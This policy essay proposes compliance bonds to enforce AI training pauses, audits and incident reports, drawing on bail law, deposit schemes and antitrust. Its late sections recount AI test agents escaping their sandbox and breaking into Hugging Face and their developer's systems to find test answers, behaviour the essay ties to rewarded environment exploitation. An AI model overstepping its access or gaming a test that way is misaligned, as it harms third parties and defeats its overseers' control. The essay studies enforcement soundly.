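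Excusing even two days without conditions would be dangerous, since D could finish a large training run in that time. The court should excuse the two days only if D switches off the machines the assessor can't see and lets the assessor confirm this from power readings or an unaltered log. For the other three days, D should forfeit the ordinary daily tranche of $23.4 million, for a total of about $70 million. If D's engineers kept working on the cluster, there was no emergency that required excluding the assessor, and D should pay for all five days. If logs are missing, the court should presume that D was training, which would also put the $514 million first-day tranche at risk.

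At 2 a.m., an engineer restarts a paused training run without approval. An alert wakes a manager, who stops the run at 7 a.m. D deletes the new version of the model and reports the violation before noon.

D is in default because its systems did the forbidden work. The engineer acted deliberately, but nobody with authority over the run knew about it, so D should forfeit 25% of the first-day tranche, or $128.5 million. That is a large penalty for five hours of forbidden work, but D decides who can start a large training run and could have required a second person's approval. If D lost nothing, it would have little reason to tighten its controls, and ambitious managers could benefit when employees broke the rules on their own initiative.

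The forfeiture should rise to 50% if D ignored earlier warnings about the engineer or left the controls open. It should be the full $514 million if a manager encouraged the restart. An agency should look at how D treats the engineer afterward, since ZTE paid bonuses to employees it claimed to have disciplined. If the model restarted the run by itself, the engineer's state of mind would be no help.

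**D resumes because a rival never stopped.** The government has ordered D and a rival to pause training. On day 20, D learns that the rival is still training, announces that the pause is now pointless, and resumes training.

D should forfeit the full amount, with no reduction for honesty, because it chose to resume and nothing made stopping impossible. Florida's rule against economic excuses supports the same result. If D continued through day 45, it would lose $514 million for the first day and $23.4 million for each of the next 25, about $1.1 billion in total.

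D's argument that stopping alone could leave the less careful company in the lead is serious, and Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its unilateral promise to pause. But if D could resume on that basis, each company could use rumors about the other to justify resuming. D should send its evidence to the agency, which can forfeit the rival's bond. D should also ask a court to lift or change its own order, and must stay paused while it waits.

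A voluntary pact between the two companies is different, because each may have agreed to stop only if the other did. The pact could end D's duty once an independent monitor certifies that the rival has resumed. D would then owe nothing if it waited for the certificate, but if it restarted the day before because of a news report, it should lose that day's tranche.

### Who should decide

The agency is best placed to declare a forfeiture, because it receives the audit reports and hears from the assessor, but it should not also make the final decision on whether D is excused. Immigration bonds come close to giving one agency both roles. The official who holds the file decides whether there was a breach, and must give reasons and explain how to appeal. Under a 2020 rule, summarized in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS proposes new requirements for surety companies underwriting immigration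 bonds*, a federally approved surety must first appeal within the department and raise all its defenses there.

A recent Supreme Court decision gives Congress some room to let an agency act first. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had assessed penalties of about $57 million against AT&T and $47 million against Verizon for mishandling customers' location data, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders*. The companies argued that the Seventh Amendment entitled them to a jury. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) contrasts the case with *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), in which the Court barred the Securities and Exchange Commission from using its own proceedings to impose penalties for securities fraud.

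The FCC won in June 2026. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Federal Communications Commission v. AT&T, Inc* (2026) explains that the FCC's forfeiture orders do not finally settle what a company owes and its findings of fact are not conclusive. If the government sues to collect, the company gets a completely new trial. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Says Quick Jury Trial Not Needed on FCC Fines* (2026) adds that the companies did not have to pay right away.

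That last point is a problem for a compliance bond, because D has already handed over the money or arranged for banks to do so. A court might decide that the agency had taken D's property before any trial. Holding the money in a separate account until a court ruled would reduce that risk. The court would consider the facts afresh, with a jury if the Constitution required one. D could waive a jury when it posted the bond, as New Jersey's standard bail form requires. But the waiver would be easier to challenge if Congress had made the bond compulsory.

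An arbitrator would be quicker than a court and could keep trade secrets out of public view. However, only a handful of companies would have large bonds, and an arbitrator who wanted more work from them would have a reason to be lenient. Other developers would also learn little from private rulings about what counts as an excuse. A court-appointed technical expert could still settle narrow questions within three days, such as whether a disputed job was safety work. For a voluntary pact among developers in different countries, arbitration might be the only practical choice.

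State bail rules are a reasonable guide to deadlines. Florida clerks must send notice of a forfeiture within five days, and a certificate that they sent it is enough to prove notice even if the surety never received it. New Jersey courts wait 75 days before entering judgment, hear requests for relief within five weeks, and normally allow only one 30-day postponement. The agency could send its reasons and evidence to a named officer at D within five working days of discovering a default. D would then have 30 days to ask a federal judge for relief and would get a hearing within another five weeks.

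If the agency sent its notice late, D should get one extra day to respond for each day of delay, rather than getting the bond back as a California surety might. Either side could appeal, and the judge would have to explain both the reason for the forfeiture and the amount. That explanation would address Judge Kleinfeld's complaint and give the appeals court something to review.

### Where the money should go

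An agency that keeps forfeited bonds has a reason to declare defaults. The main American example is Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). According to a budget document from the Department of Justice, which ran the immigration service before the Department of Homeland Security existed, the first $8 million collected from breached bonds went to the Treasury, and the rest went into a fund that could pay for collecting bonds and detaining immigrants.

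The Stanford Immigrants' Rights Clinic and UC Davis Immigration Law Clinic's *Following the Money* (2019) found from government records that ICE declared about 656 cash bonds breached each month between October 2017 and July 2018. ICE appeared able to put at least $39.4 million from those ten months into a fund that can pay for more detention beds. Its officers also have some discretion over what counts as a breach. The clinics, which represent immigrants, see a conflict of interest and want Congress to stop the Department of Homeland Security from keeping the money. The figures show that ICE has a financial incentive to declare breaches, but not that it has declared any it would otherwise have excused.

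The same conflict would be much larger for an AI agency. If its budget were $200 million a year, D's pause bond would cover more than seven years of spending. Even honest officials would find it hard to convince D, or a judge, that the money hadn't influenced their decision. Splitting the money among governments doesn't remove the problem. New Jersey divides forfeited bail between the state and the county, but the county's own lawyers negotiate refunds with sureties.

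Forfeited money should therefore go to the general fund of the Treasury, and the agency's budget should not depend on how much it collects. Auditors and assessors should get none of it, because they supply the evidence. Rivals should not get it either, even under a voluntary pact, because they would then profit from accusing one another. Many of the groups that would apply for grants from an AI safety research fund also evaluate developers, so giving the money to such a fund could create a similar conflict of interest, despite its appeal.

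With nothing to gain, the agency might declare too few defaults to avoid a difficult fight with D. The duty to declare a forfeiture after every documented default would limit this, particularly if the agency had to publish each default and its result.

The agency should also be required to return deposits. People who post immigration bonds have to claim their refunds by sending in the original contract and a cancellation notice, which some never receive. By July 2018, the department's account for unclaimed bond money held $204.8 million. One woman, whose husband's case had ended in his favor, visited two ICE offices and was still waiting for her $3,000 more than three months later. D would claim its $1.54 billion, but each week's delay would cost it about $1.2 million. The agency should return the deposit automatically, with interest, within ten days of the end of D's duty.

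## Where the comparison with a fleeing defendant fails for firms

Bail depends on a defendant having one body, which the police can seize, and on a court usually still being able to hold the trial afterward. A company has no body to seize, and it can work through a subsidiary, move to another country or dissolve. If it finishes a training run during a pause, catching it later does not undo the run.

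A company is easier to find than a person. Oscar Grijalva could remove his ankle monitor and disappear, but Developer D can't hide its offices, its customers or a data center full of chips. The agency will nearly always know where D is, though it may not know what D is doing there or which legal entity is doing it.

### Routes of evasion

Only the company that signs a bond owes the money, so D can most cheaply avoid forfeiture by having another company do the forbidden work. The terms below build on the FRONTIER Act's clause extending a suspension order to affiliates and successors.

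| What D might do | Term that answers it | What the term misses |
|---|---|---|
| Train in a foreign data center | The condition covers work anywhere in the world, and D must list every large computing contract | A foreign government may keep inspectors out |
| Use a subsidiary or a new company | A breach by any company that D controls or funds counts as D's breach | Shareholders who start a separate company with their own money |
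| Sell the model or the chips | D needs the agency's consent, and the buyer must post a bond before the sale closes | A secret transfer of the model |
| Merge with another developer | The merged company takes over the bond, and the agency recalculates the amount | Little, if the merger is public |
| Pay its cash out to shareholders | The agency or a bank already holds the security | Any fine larger than the bond |
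| Dissolve | The bond stays in force until D has deleted its models or passed them to a bonded owner | Employees who take their knowledge elsewhere |

The definition of an affiliate needs the most care. Suppose D owns 19% of a startup, pays for most of its computing and has a right to use whatever it trains. A test based on majority ownership would not cover this startup, so the bond should also cover any company whose models D has paid for and may use. Ordinary sales of computing at market prices should not count, or a cloud provider would have to be responsible for hundreds of customers.

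If the consent rule let officials block any sale they disliked, it would give them control over mergers that have nothing to do with safety. The agency should be able to refuse only if the buyer hasn't posted adequate security, and should have to decide within, say, ten working days.

No term in D's bond can bind employees who leave. If forty researchers resign during a pause and start a new company with outside money, D has not defaulted and the new company has promised nothing. D can't easily stop them, because California, where several of the largest American developers are based, voids most agreements not to compete. Only a law that applied directly to the new company could restrict it.

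### Firms that cannot pay

The economist Steven Shavell described the "judgment-proof problem" in a 1986 article of that name. A party that can't pay for all the harm it might cause has only its own assets to lose. It therefore takes too little care and has too little reason to buy insurance against harm it would never have to pay for.

Fines have the same weakness. Suppose a startup with $200 million in assets could gain $400 million by breaking a pause, and has a 60% chance of having to pay a $1 billion fine. The expected fine of $600 million should deter the startup if it could pay in full, but it can lose at most $200 million, so its expected loss is only $120 million. If its owners pay themselves $150 million before the court rules, and nobody recovers that money, the expected loss falls to $30 million.

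A posted bond stops the owners from emptying the accounts, but it doesn't add to the startup's assets. Even with no refunds, deterring a $400 million gain would take a bond of about $667 million, and the startup has less than a third of that. If the law made the bond a condition of training, the startup could train only if investors put up the rest, and those investors would then have their own reason to monitor the startup. That largely solves the problem, though it also keeps out safe companies that can't find backers.

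A bank's promise to pay doesn't work as well unless the bank demands full collateral. If the bank paid $667 million and the startup could repay only $200 million, the agency would have its money, but the startup would still have risked no more than before.

Shavell's judgment-proof problem, in which a party can't pay for all the harm it causes, is less severe for a compliance bond than for liability. The bond has to exceed only the developer's gain from defaulting, which may be far smaller than the harm. But if defaulting gave the developer a decisive lead, the gain would exceed what even a company as rich as D could pay.

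### Substitutes for arrest

A missed hearing leads to an arrest warrant as well as a forfeiture. The agency needs other ways to stop a company.

A judge can issue an injunction ordering a developer to stop training. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the injunction also binds the developer's officers and employees, and anyone else who knows about it and helps them break it. If the developer disobeys, the judge can fine it daily until it complies, and can jail an executive who is able to obey but refuses. Large fines may take longer to impose, however, because they can require a jury trial. In a 1994 case about a miners' strike, the Supreme Court held that $52 million in fines for widespread violations of a complex injunction were criminal penalties, which entitled the union to a jury. The developer's lawyers would cite that case if a judge fined it for training in several data centers.

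The federal government has already done something similar to suspending a firm's permission to operate, without holding a deposit. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers. These cases show that officials can quickly keep a model from customers, who would notice if it were still available. They are much weaker evidence that officials could stop training inside a company.

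*Controlling the chips.* An inspector who could switch off D's machines would come closest to a police officer with a warrant. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that would allow this kind of control. It would prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would need continuous physical access until reliable monitoring devices could be built into the chips. American law is far from allowing this. Ordering cloud companies to cut D off would be simpler, but D could keep using chips it owned.

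*Duties on named officers.* D cannot be jailed, but the officer who certifies each week that training has stopped could be prosecuted for a false certificate. The FRONTIER Act would also allow up to ten years in prison for willfully defying a suspension order. The officer could also post a personal bond of perhaps $2 million, which D would be forbidden to reimburse. The bond might worry a salaried head of training, but it would hardly affect a founder whose shares could rise by billions.

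When the government orders a pause, a bond should supplement these measures, not replace them. Losing the money can penalize D for a training run, but it can't stop the run. Bail research doesn't support relying on money alone either, because the defendants who had posted bail also faced arrest.

The bond, like ZTE's escrow account, adds a lesser penalty that officials might be willing to use. The agency could declare a forfeiture and ask a judge for an injunction on the first day, then suspend D's registration if D still hadn't stopped two days later.

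A bond could play a larger part in enforcing an audit requirement, since a report that arrives a month late is usually still useful. It could also be the only penalty for breaking a voluntary pledge.

### When one default encourages another

Unlike a defendant who skips court, an AI developer that breaks a pause gives its rivals a reason to do the same. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who controls the pace of AI development, points out that a company that stops alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier.

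A rival's default increases the bond needed to deter D. D gains $740 million by breaking a 45-day pause while its rivals obey, so it needs a $1.54 billion bond. If a rival resumes training and D expects to lose another $600 million in sales to the rival's better model unless it resumes too, D's gain from defaulting rises to $1.34 billion and the necessary bond to $2.79 billion. The agency would have to collect another $1.25 billion from D during a crisis, or stop the rival before D lost those sales.

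### Deposits that bind only if everyone pays

Economists have studied the use of deposits when everyone gains if all contribute, but each party would rather let the others do it. In *Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions*, Gerber and Wichardt (2009) proposed a two-stage scheme. Each party first chooses whether to pay a deposit to a neutral institution. If all of them pay, each party that then contributes its agreed share gets its deposit back, and any party that doesn't loses it. If any party declines to pay the deposit, the institution returns the others' deposits and nobody has to contribute.

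An earlier version of the paper, *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions* (2007), sets out the mathematics. Let *c* be a party's agreed contribution, *a* the cost to that party of each unit it contributes, and *b* the benefit that it gets from each unit contributed by anyone, itself included. If *a* is greater than *b*, contributing costs the party more than it gets back from its own contribution. The deposit must exceed that net cost:

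deposit > (*a* − *b*) × *c*

Suppose D and two rivals, E and F, are considering a joint pause that would cost each of them $600 million. Every dollar that one of them gives up is worth 50 cents to each of the three, because it reduces the risk of a disaster that would damage the whole industry. So *a* is 1, *b* is 0.5 and *c* is $600 million. The results, in millions of dollars, are:

| Developers that pause | Each one that pauses | Each one that continues, with no deposit | Each one that continues and loses a $350 million deposit |
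|---|---|---|---|
| Three | +300 | | |
| Two | 0 | +600 | +250 |
| One | −300 | +300 | −50 |
| None | | 0 | −350 |

Without deposits, D does $300 million better by continuing, whatever E and F do. The same is true of E and F, so all three continue and none of them gains anything. A deposit above $300 million reverses the incentive. With a $350 million deposit, D does $50 million better by pausing, whatever the others do.

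Paying the deposit is also safe for D, because if E refuses to pay, D gets its money back and is free to keep training. If all three pay, D ends up $300 million better off. But D gains nothing by paying when it expects E to refuse, so the scheme can also get stuck with nobody paying.

The $350 million figure assumes that the institution detects every violation and never refunds a forfeited deposit. With the 60% chance of forfeiture and 20% refund assumed for D's own bond, each deposit would have to exceed $625 million. A developer would need enough money to cover both the deposit and the $600 million cost of pausing. Gerber and Wichardt suggest dividing an expensive task into steps and returning the deposit after each one. With three 15-day steps, D would need only about $208 million on deposit at a time. This works better for pollution, which countries can reduce gradually, than for training,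 because D could complete a valuable run during the first step.

A pause with a known end date might also fail because nobody has any future cooperation to lose on the last day, so everyone might resume a day early. Expecting that, they might resume two days early, and so on back to the first day. *Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026) proves that voluntary deposits, paid in each period and returned at the end, can prevent this. Spreading the payments out is cheaper than posting everything at the start, because later payments are tied up for less time. But in the paper's model, every party sees what the others have done in each period, and AI developers can't see this about each other. Gradual payments would also leave little money at risk on the first day.

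### Lessons from climate treaties

Governments face the same problem over greenhouse gases, and no world court can fine a country that breaks its promises. Hovi, Greaker and colleagues (2012) pointed out in *A credible compliance enforcement system for the climate regime* that a country could refuse the penalty for missing its Kyoto Protocol target. They proposed that each country deposit a significant sum when it ratified a treaty and add to it every year until the commitment period began. Countries that met their targets would get everything back at the end of that period, and the others would lose some or all of their deposits.

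Hovi and colleagues recommended that each country deposit at least the full cost of cutting its emissions. By that standard D would deposit $600 million for the joint pause, twice Gerber and Wichardt's minimum. The larger sum leaves some room for undetected violations and for benefits that turn out smaller than expected.

A laboratory experiment suggests that how well deposits work depends heavily on membership. In *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2013), participants decided whether to join an agreement and pay a deposit before choosing their contributions. When the agreement took effect only if everyone joined, the group achieved nearly the best possible result. When it could go ahead with only some members, deposits were far less effective and sometimes made things worse.

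If every frontier AI developer has to join the pause, any one of them can prevent it. If the pause goes ahead without one, that developer has no deposit to lose and profits from the others' restraint. Barrett similarly argued in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a climate treaty has to enforce participation as well as compliance. Trade restrictions could put pressure on countries that stay out, but Barrett warned that strong restrictions might lack credibility and legitimacy.

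### Joint pauses among AI developers

Anthropic has already made a conditional offer of roughly this kind. In June 2026 it published an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark that warned of AI systems designing and training their own successors. Anthropic said it expected that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026). Fortune (2026) described the essay in stronger terms, as a call for an industrywide pause.

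A deposit could help turn an expectation into a promise. Anthropic could place money in escrow on terms that took effect only when named rivals had matched it. If they never did, Anthropic would get the money back and lose little except interest. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI, among others, said in September that AI development should slow down (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*), and a matching deposit would show whether they would pay to make that happen.

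The parties would still have to agree on what starts the pause. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a five-step plan in which evaluators first test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and on similar models. Other developers are told and also pause work on similar models. Researchers then investigate the danger and add safeguards. Work resumes once the models meet a safety threshold.

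Alaga and Schuett's plan has four versions: voluntary pauses under public pressure, a contract among developers, separate agreements with a shared auditor, and a legal requirement. They concede that a developer bound by a contract could pay the penalty and keep working. D could do the same if its deposit were too small.

The shared auditor would suit a bond best, because its dated notice would show exactly when each developer had to stop. The auditor should list the models each notice covers, because if the notice applied to "similar" models, D could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in a dispute over whether its model resembled E's. The bond should also secure the duty to submit models for testing, or a developer could avoid every pause by never submitting them.

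Under a more recent proposal, one company's test result would not stop another company's work. Dario Amodei has suggested a 60- to 90-day pause before a developer uses a new model to build the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Each developer's pause would follow its own model, so D would owe its bond only for its own conduct. The hard part would be proving that D's engineers had not used the new model to write training code. David Sacks, a White House adviser, dismissed the plan as regulatory capture.

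### The antitrust objection

A pact among developers to pause might be illegal in the United States under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they ordinarily condemn agreements to limit output without considering any justification. Felstead argues that a court could treat a coordinated pause as an agreement to limit output. Even a court that did weigh the benefits might not count safety among them. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

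Deposits would increase the legal risk. Felstead observes that the features that make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties, would also prove that an agreement existed. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), he found little risk in truly voluntary pauses and considerable risk in a contract among developers. A shared auditor with objective tests would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still restrict another company's output.

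In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would require an antitrust waiver, and Sam Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. A signed escrow agreement would give future plaintiffs much stronger evidence than these statements.

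An antitrust exemption would remove the risk, but it could also protect ordinary collusion. Hanley and Rao (2026) oppose an exemption in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and call the industry's request for one a ruse. Felstead doesn't support a general exemption either.

A legal duty to pause is the better answer, because a developer that stops to comply with a statute is not conspiring with its rivals. Congress could require every large developer to post a bond with the agency and to pause when the agency ordered it to. The developers would owe money to the agency, not to one another, and would not need to negotiate. A statute would also solve the problem of developers declining to join, because any developer that refused to post a bond would lose its permission to operate.

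Some legal risk would remain. The statute would not protect a side agreement to delay products longer than the order required, and it might not settle claims under European competition law. Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have been considering new guidance on cooperation among competitors. Such guidance could reassure developers about federal enforcement, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue.

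### Foreign developers and governments

The United States can make a foreign developer post a bond only if it controls something the developer wants, such as access to American customers, cloud services or chips. ZTE put $400 million in escrow because it couldn't operate without American technology. A developer that had its own chips and sold only at home would have no comparable reason to pay.

Even after a foreign developer posts money in an American bank, the agency can't enter the developer's data centers without the local government's permission. The bond's access clause should therefore apply even when that government refuses. This is harsh on a developer that wants to cooperate, but otherwise a friendly government could protect a developer from every inspection.

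Foreign competition also limits how long an American pause could usefully last. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A 45-day order would use up only part of that lead, but a pause of several years would require an agreement with China. They thought even a halt by both countries would probably last only a couple of years before someone else caught up, unless it was enforced worldwide.

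When the party that might default is a government, no court can make it pay, so someone outside its control has to hold the security. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) identified three difficulties with using such an arrangement to back a different promise, that the United States would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. If the money is returned on a fixed date, the government can wait until then and break its promise afterwards. A sum that seems enormous now might be trivial to a country that advanced AI had made far richer. And a government with powerful enough weapons could take the money back by force.

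Patell and Guest suggest using chips as the security. The United States could keep a large number of AI chips in another country and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. This would suit a pause better than cash, because a government that defaulted would lose some of the means to continue training. But a host that could keep the chips would have a reason to invent a violation, so the agreement should require it to disable them instead. Patell and Guest call the idea speculative and think the United States is very unlikely to accept it today.

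A pause between governments therefore depends mainly on whether each could discover a violation and respond in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses this as the test for any voluntary pause between the United States and China. The necessary inspections have some precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let each other's inspectors visit their missile sites. A deposit could still penalize smaller breaches, such as turning an inspector away, but neither government could rely on it to stop the other from secretly building a decisive lead.

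## Where the comparison fails for AI models

Unlike a defendant who jumps bail, an AI model that escapes its developer's control can be in many places at once, has no money to lose, and may finish doing harm before anyone declares a default. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI would have forfeited nothing if it had posted bonds like Developer D's.

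### Copies, money and time

A model consists mainly of its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that its developer adjusts during training. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model. If D's model takes up two terabytes, a thief with a ten-gigabit connection could copy it in about 27 minutes, and D would still have the original. If the police later seized the thief's disk, they couldn't tell whether other copies existed. The officers who found Stephen Ivers in his motel room didn't have this problem, because a person can be in only one place at a time.

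Recovering one copy of a stolen model achieves much less than catching a fugitive, so D should get no refund for it. D should also get no refund if it publishes the weights during a pause and takes them down an hour later, because everyone who downloaded them can keep using them.

A model also has no savings to lose and no relatives whose homes are at risk. D could train it to care about D's money, but a model that reliably protected D's interests would hardly need the threat of forfeiture. The bond affects only people: the executives who set the schedule, the engineers who build the test environment and the staff who answer alerts. D is therefore like a surety, which pays when someone else misbehaves. But D deserves less sympathy than the two men who lost money over Akrum Alrahib's conduct, because D made the model, chose what to reward in training and can switch it off.

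Even within D, the bond doesn't give everyone the same incentive. An engineer who gets an alert at 3 a.m. won't personally lose any of the bond, but may well be blamed for stopping an expensive test that turns out to be harmless. D would have to give that engineer clear authority to stop the test and promise that nobody will punish a false alarm.

The last difference is timing. Ivers's escape delayed his sentencing by less than a day. An escaped model can do its damage in hours, while the procedure proposed for D gives the agency five working days just to send its notice. The prospect of forfeiture may make D more careful, but the forfeiture will usually come too late to prevent the damage.

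### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of the company's internal systems and moved through them over a weekend. The agent reached some internal datasets and credentials, but the company found no tampering with its public models. Hugging Face notified law enforcement but didn't know whose model was responsible.

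On 21 July OpenAI announced that the models were its own. According to OpenAI (2026), it had been testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The models got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. OpenAI's evidence suggested that the models were single-mindedly trying to solve the test.

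OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model and restricted researchers' access to it. On 28 July, it said it had never intended to release the model. These measures work only if the developer controls every copy, and OpenAI did not report that any copy had left its systems.

*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes two earlier warnings revealed in OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and on-call staff decided that the test didn't need to stop. About a month earlier, an internal team had seen agents using the internet without permission. After both warnings, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Much of this happened within 13 hours, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging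 Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

The agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they read 956 stored secrets. Part of that intrusion began on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting weaknesses in their environment, which may have encouraged this behavior.

### How a bond would have treated it

D's audit bond would not have applied, because an internal test is not an outside audit. The bond could have mattered later if OpenAI had hidden the May and June warnings from its auditor. D's pause bond would not have applied either, because no suspension order is known to have covered the model. After OpenAI's announcement, House members unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

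The case would have been harder if an order had been in force. The sample pause condition allows approved safety work, and an agency might well approve a test of how dangerous a suspended model is. The test would have been lawful until the model left its test environment. Everything the model did after that would have been forbidden, even though nobody had decided to break the pause. The sample condition doesn't settle whether D would forfeit the bond in this case. It should require D to pay at least part of it, because D is best placed to prevent the breach.

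No published evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI wanted the break-in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Recklessness is more plausible, because staff saw the June alert and let the test continue. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a *New York Times* report that two employees had complained to executives about poor monitoring. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move quickly for OpenAI to release its models on time.

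California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was foreseeable and that OpenAI ignored obvious signs of escape (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that it had investigated openly and that every major AI lab faces the same problem. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing. The suit seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, so 80 violations by one defendant would cost only $200,000. The state also wants restitution and a court order.

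On D's proposed scale, a reckless breach of a pause would cost $257 million if D reported and repaired it within 24 hours, and $514 million if the agency discovered it first. OpenAI's security team noticed the activity, but the July announcement doesn't give the date, so it's unclear which amount would have applied.

OpenAI could have stopped the test after either warning and strengthened the test environment before resuming. After the break-in, it accepted slower research in exchange for stricter controls and delayed the release of its Astra model. A bond would have made such a delay look cheaper in June, but only if executives took the danger seriously. If they had put the chance of a $257 million forfeiture at 1%, the expected loss would have been about $2.6 million, which D takes in about every 70 minutes.

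### Three rules for breaches caused by a model

Suppose the agency has suspended one of D's models, and there is a 10% chance that the model will do forbidden work on its own during the suspension. Better containment would cost D $20 million and reduce that chance to 2%. As before, a breach puts $514 million at risk. If D keeps quiet about the breach, it has a 60% chance of losing that money, an average loss of $308 million. The probabilities and the cost of containment are invented to show how the rules differ.

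Under strict forfeiture, D loses the full tranche whenever the agency learns of a breach, however careful D was. Hiding a breach therefore costs D less than reporting it, so D hides it. Containment is still worth buying because it reduces D's expected loss by $24.7 million. But if D could lower its chance of being caught to 40% by keeping fewer logs, containment would save it only $16.4 million, and D would stop paying for it.

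If D forfeits the bond only for inadequate precautions, a careful D loses nothing, while a careless D still expects to lose $308 million after a hidden breach. Containment now saves D $30.8 million, so D buys it. A careful D also has no reason to hide a breach if it is sure a court will find it was careful. But if there is a 25% chance that the court won't, reporting the breach would cost D $128.5 million on average, while hiding it would cost only $77 million.

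This rule also gives D no reason to do more than the required minimum. If another $1 million of monitoring would cut the chance of a breach from 2% to 1%, a careful D would gain nothing by buying it. D would also have no reason to run fewer dangerous tests, since it could run ten times as many without risking its bond. The agency would have to keep updating the list of required precautions as models improved, and D would hold much of the evidence about whether it had followed the list.

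If D forfeits only 25% for any breach that it reports promptly, reporting costs D $128.5 million and hiding still costs $308 million, so D reports. But containment now saves D only $10.3 million, half its price, so D doesn't buy it.

Combining the last two rules solves both problems in this example. If D reports, it forfeits 25% of its bond if it was careful and 50% if it was careless, following the scale already proposed for accidents and recklessness.

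| Rule | D's loss if it reports a breach | Expected loss if it hides one | Saving from $20 million of containment | What D does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | $514 million | $308 million | $24.7 million | Contains the model, hides breaches |
| Inadequate precautions only | Nothing if careful; $514 million if careless | Nothing if careful; $308 million if careless | $30.8 million | Contains the model, reports only if sure of being found careful |
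| 25% for any reported breach | $128.5 million | $308 million | $10.3 million | Skips containment, reports |
| 25% if careful, 50% if careless | $128.5 million or $257 million | $308 million | $23.1 million | Contains the model, reports |

These results hold only by small margins. If D's chance of being caught fell below 50%, a careless D would hide its breaches even under the combined rule. That chance could be low, because a victim may notice an attack without knowing who is responsible. Hugging Face, for example, had a log of more than 17,000 events and still couldn't identify the model behind the attack.

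The developer should have to prove that it took adequate precautions. Ignoring a warning should count heavily against it, since a court can judge whether it ignored a warning more easily than it can judge the quality of a test environment.

### Bonding the 72-hour report

Most incidents will happen when no pause is in force. The FRONTIER Act, which aims in part to set national standards for incident reporting (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026), would require developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. A drafter might be tempted to make each report trigger a forfeiture, because the developer would be admitting that something had gone wrong and the agency wouldn't need to investigate.

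Making developers forfeit money for each loss of control they report would be a mistake. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each report cost $1 million, a developer in that position could save more than $80 million by classifying the incidents as ordinary software faults. Fewer incidents would be reported, but the models would be no safer, and the agency would lose the information it needs to spot a pattern.

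Developers already have reasons not to disclose incidents. Duball reported in October, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, that California had served OpenAI with a subpoena as the company was disclosing more incidents. The state sued six weeks later, accusing OpenAI of withholding details of other incidents. Investigators have to be able to act on what companies disclose, but a bond shouldn't add an automatic financial penalty for disclosure.

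The bond should secure the report itself. D would forfeit money for reporting late, leaving out facts it knew or destroying records, but never because the incident was embarrassing. The 72 hours should begin when anyone whose knowledge counts as D's learns of the incident. Reckless ignorance should count as knowledge, so that D can't delay the deadline by ignoring alerts. A breach of a pause would still count against D's pause bond.

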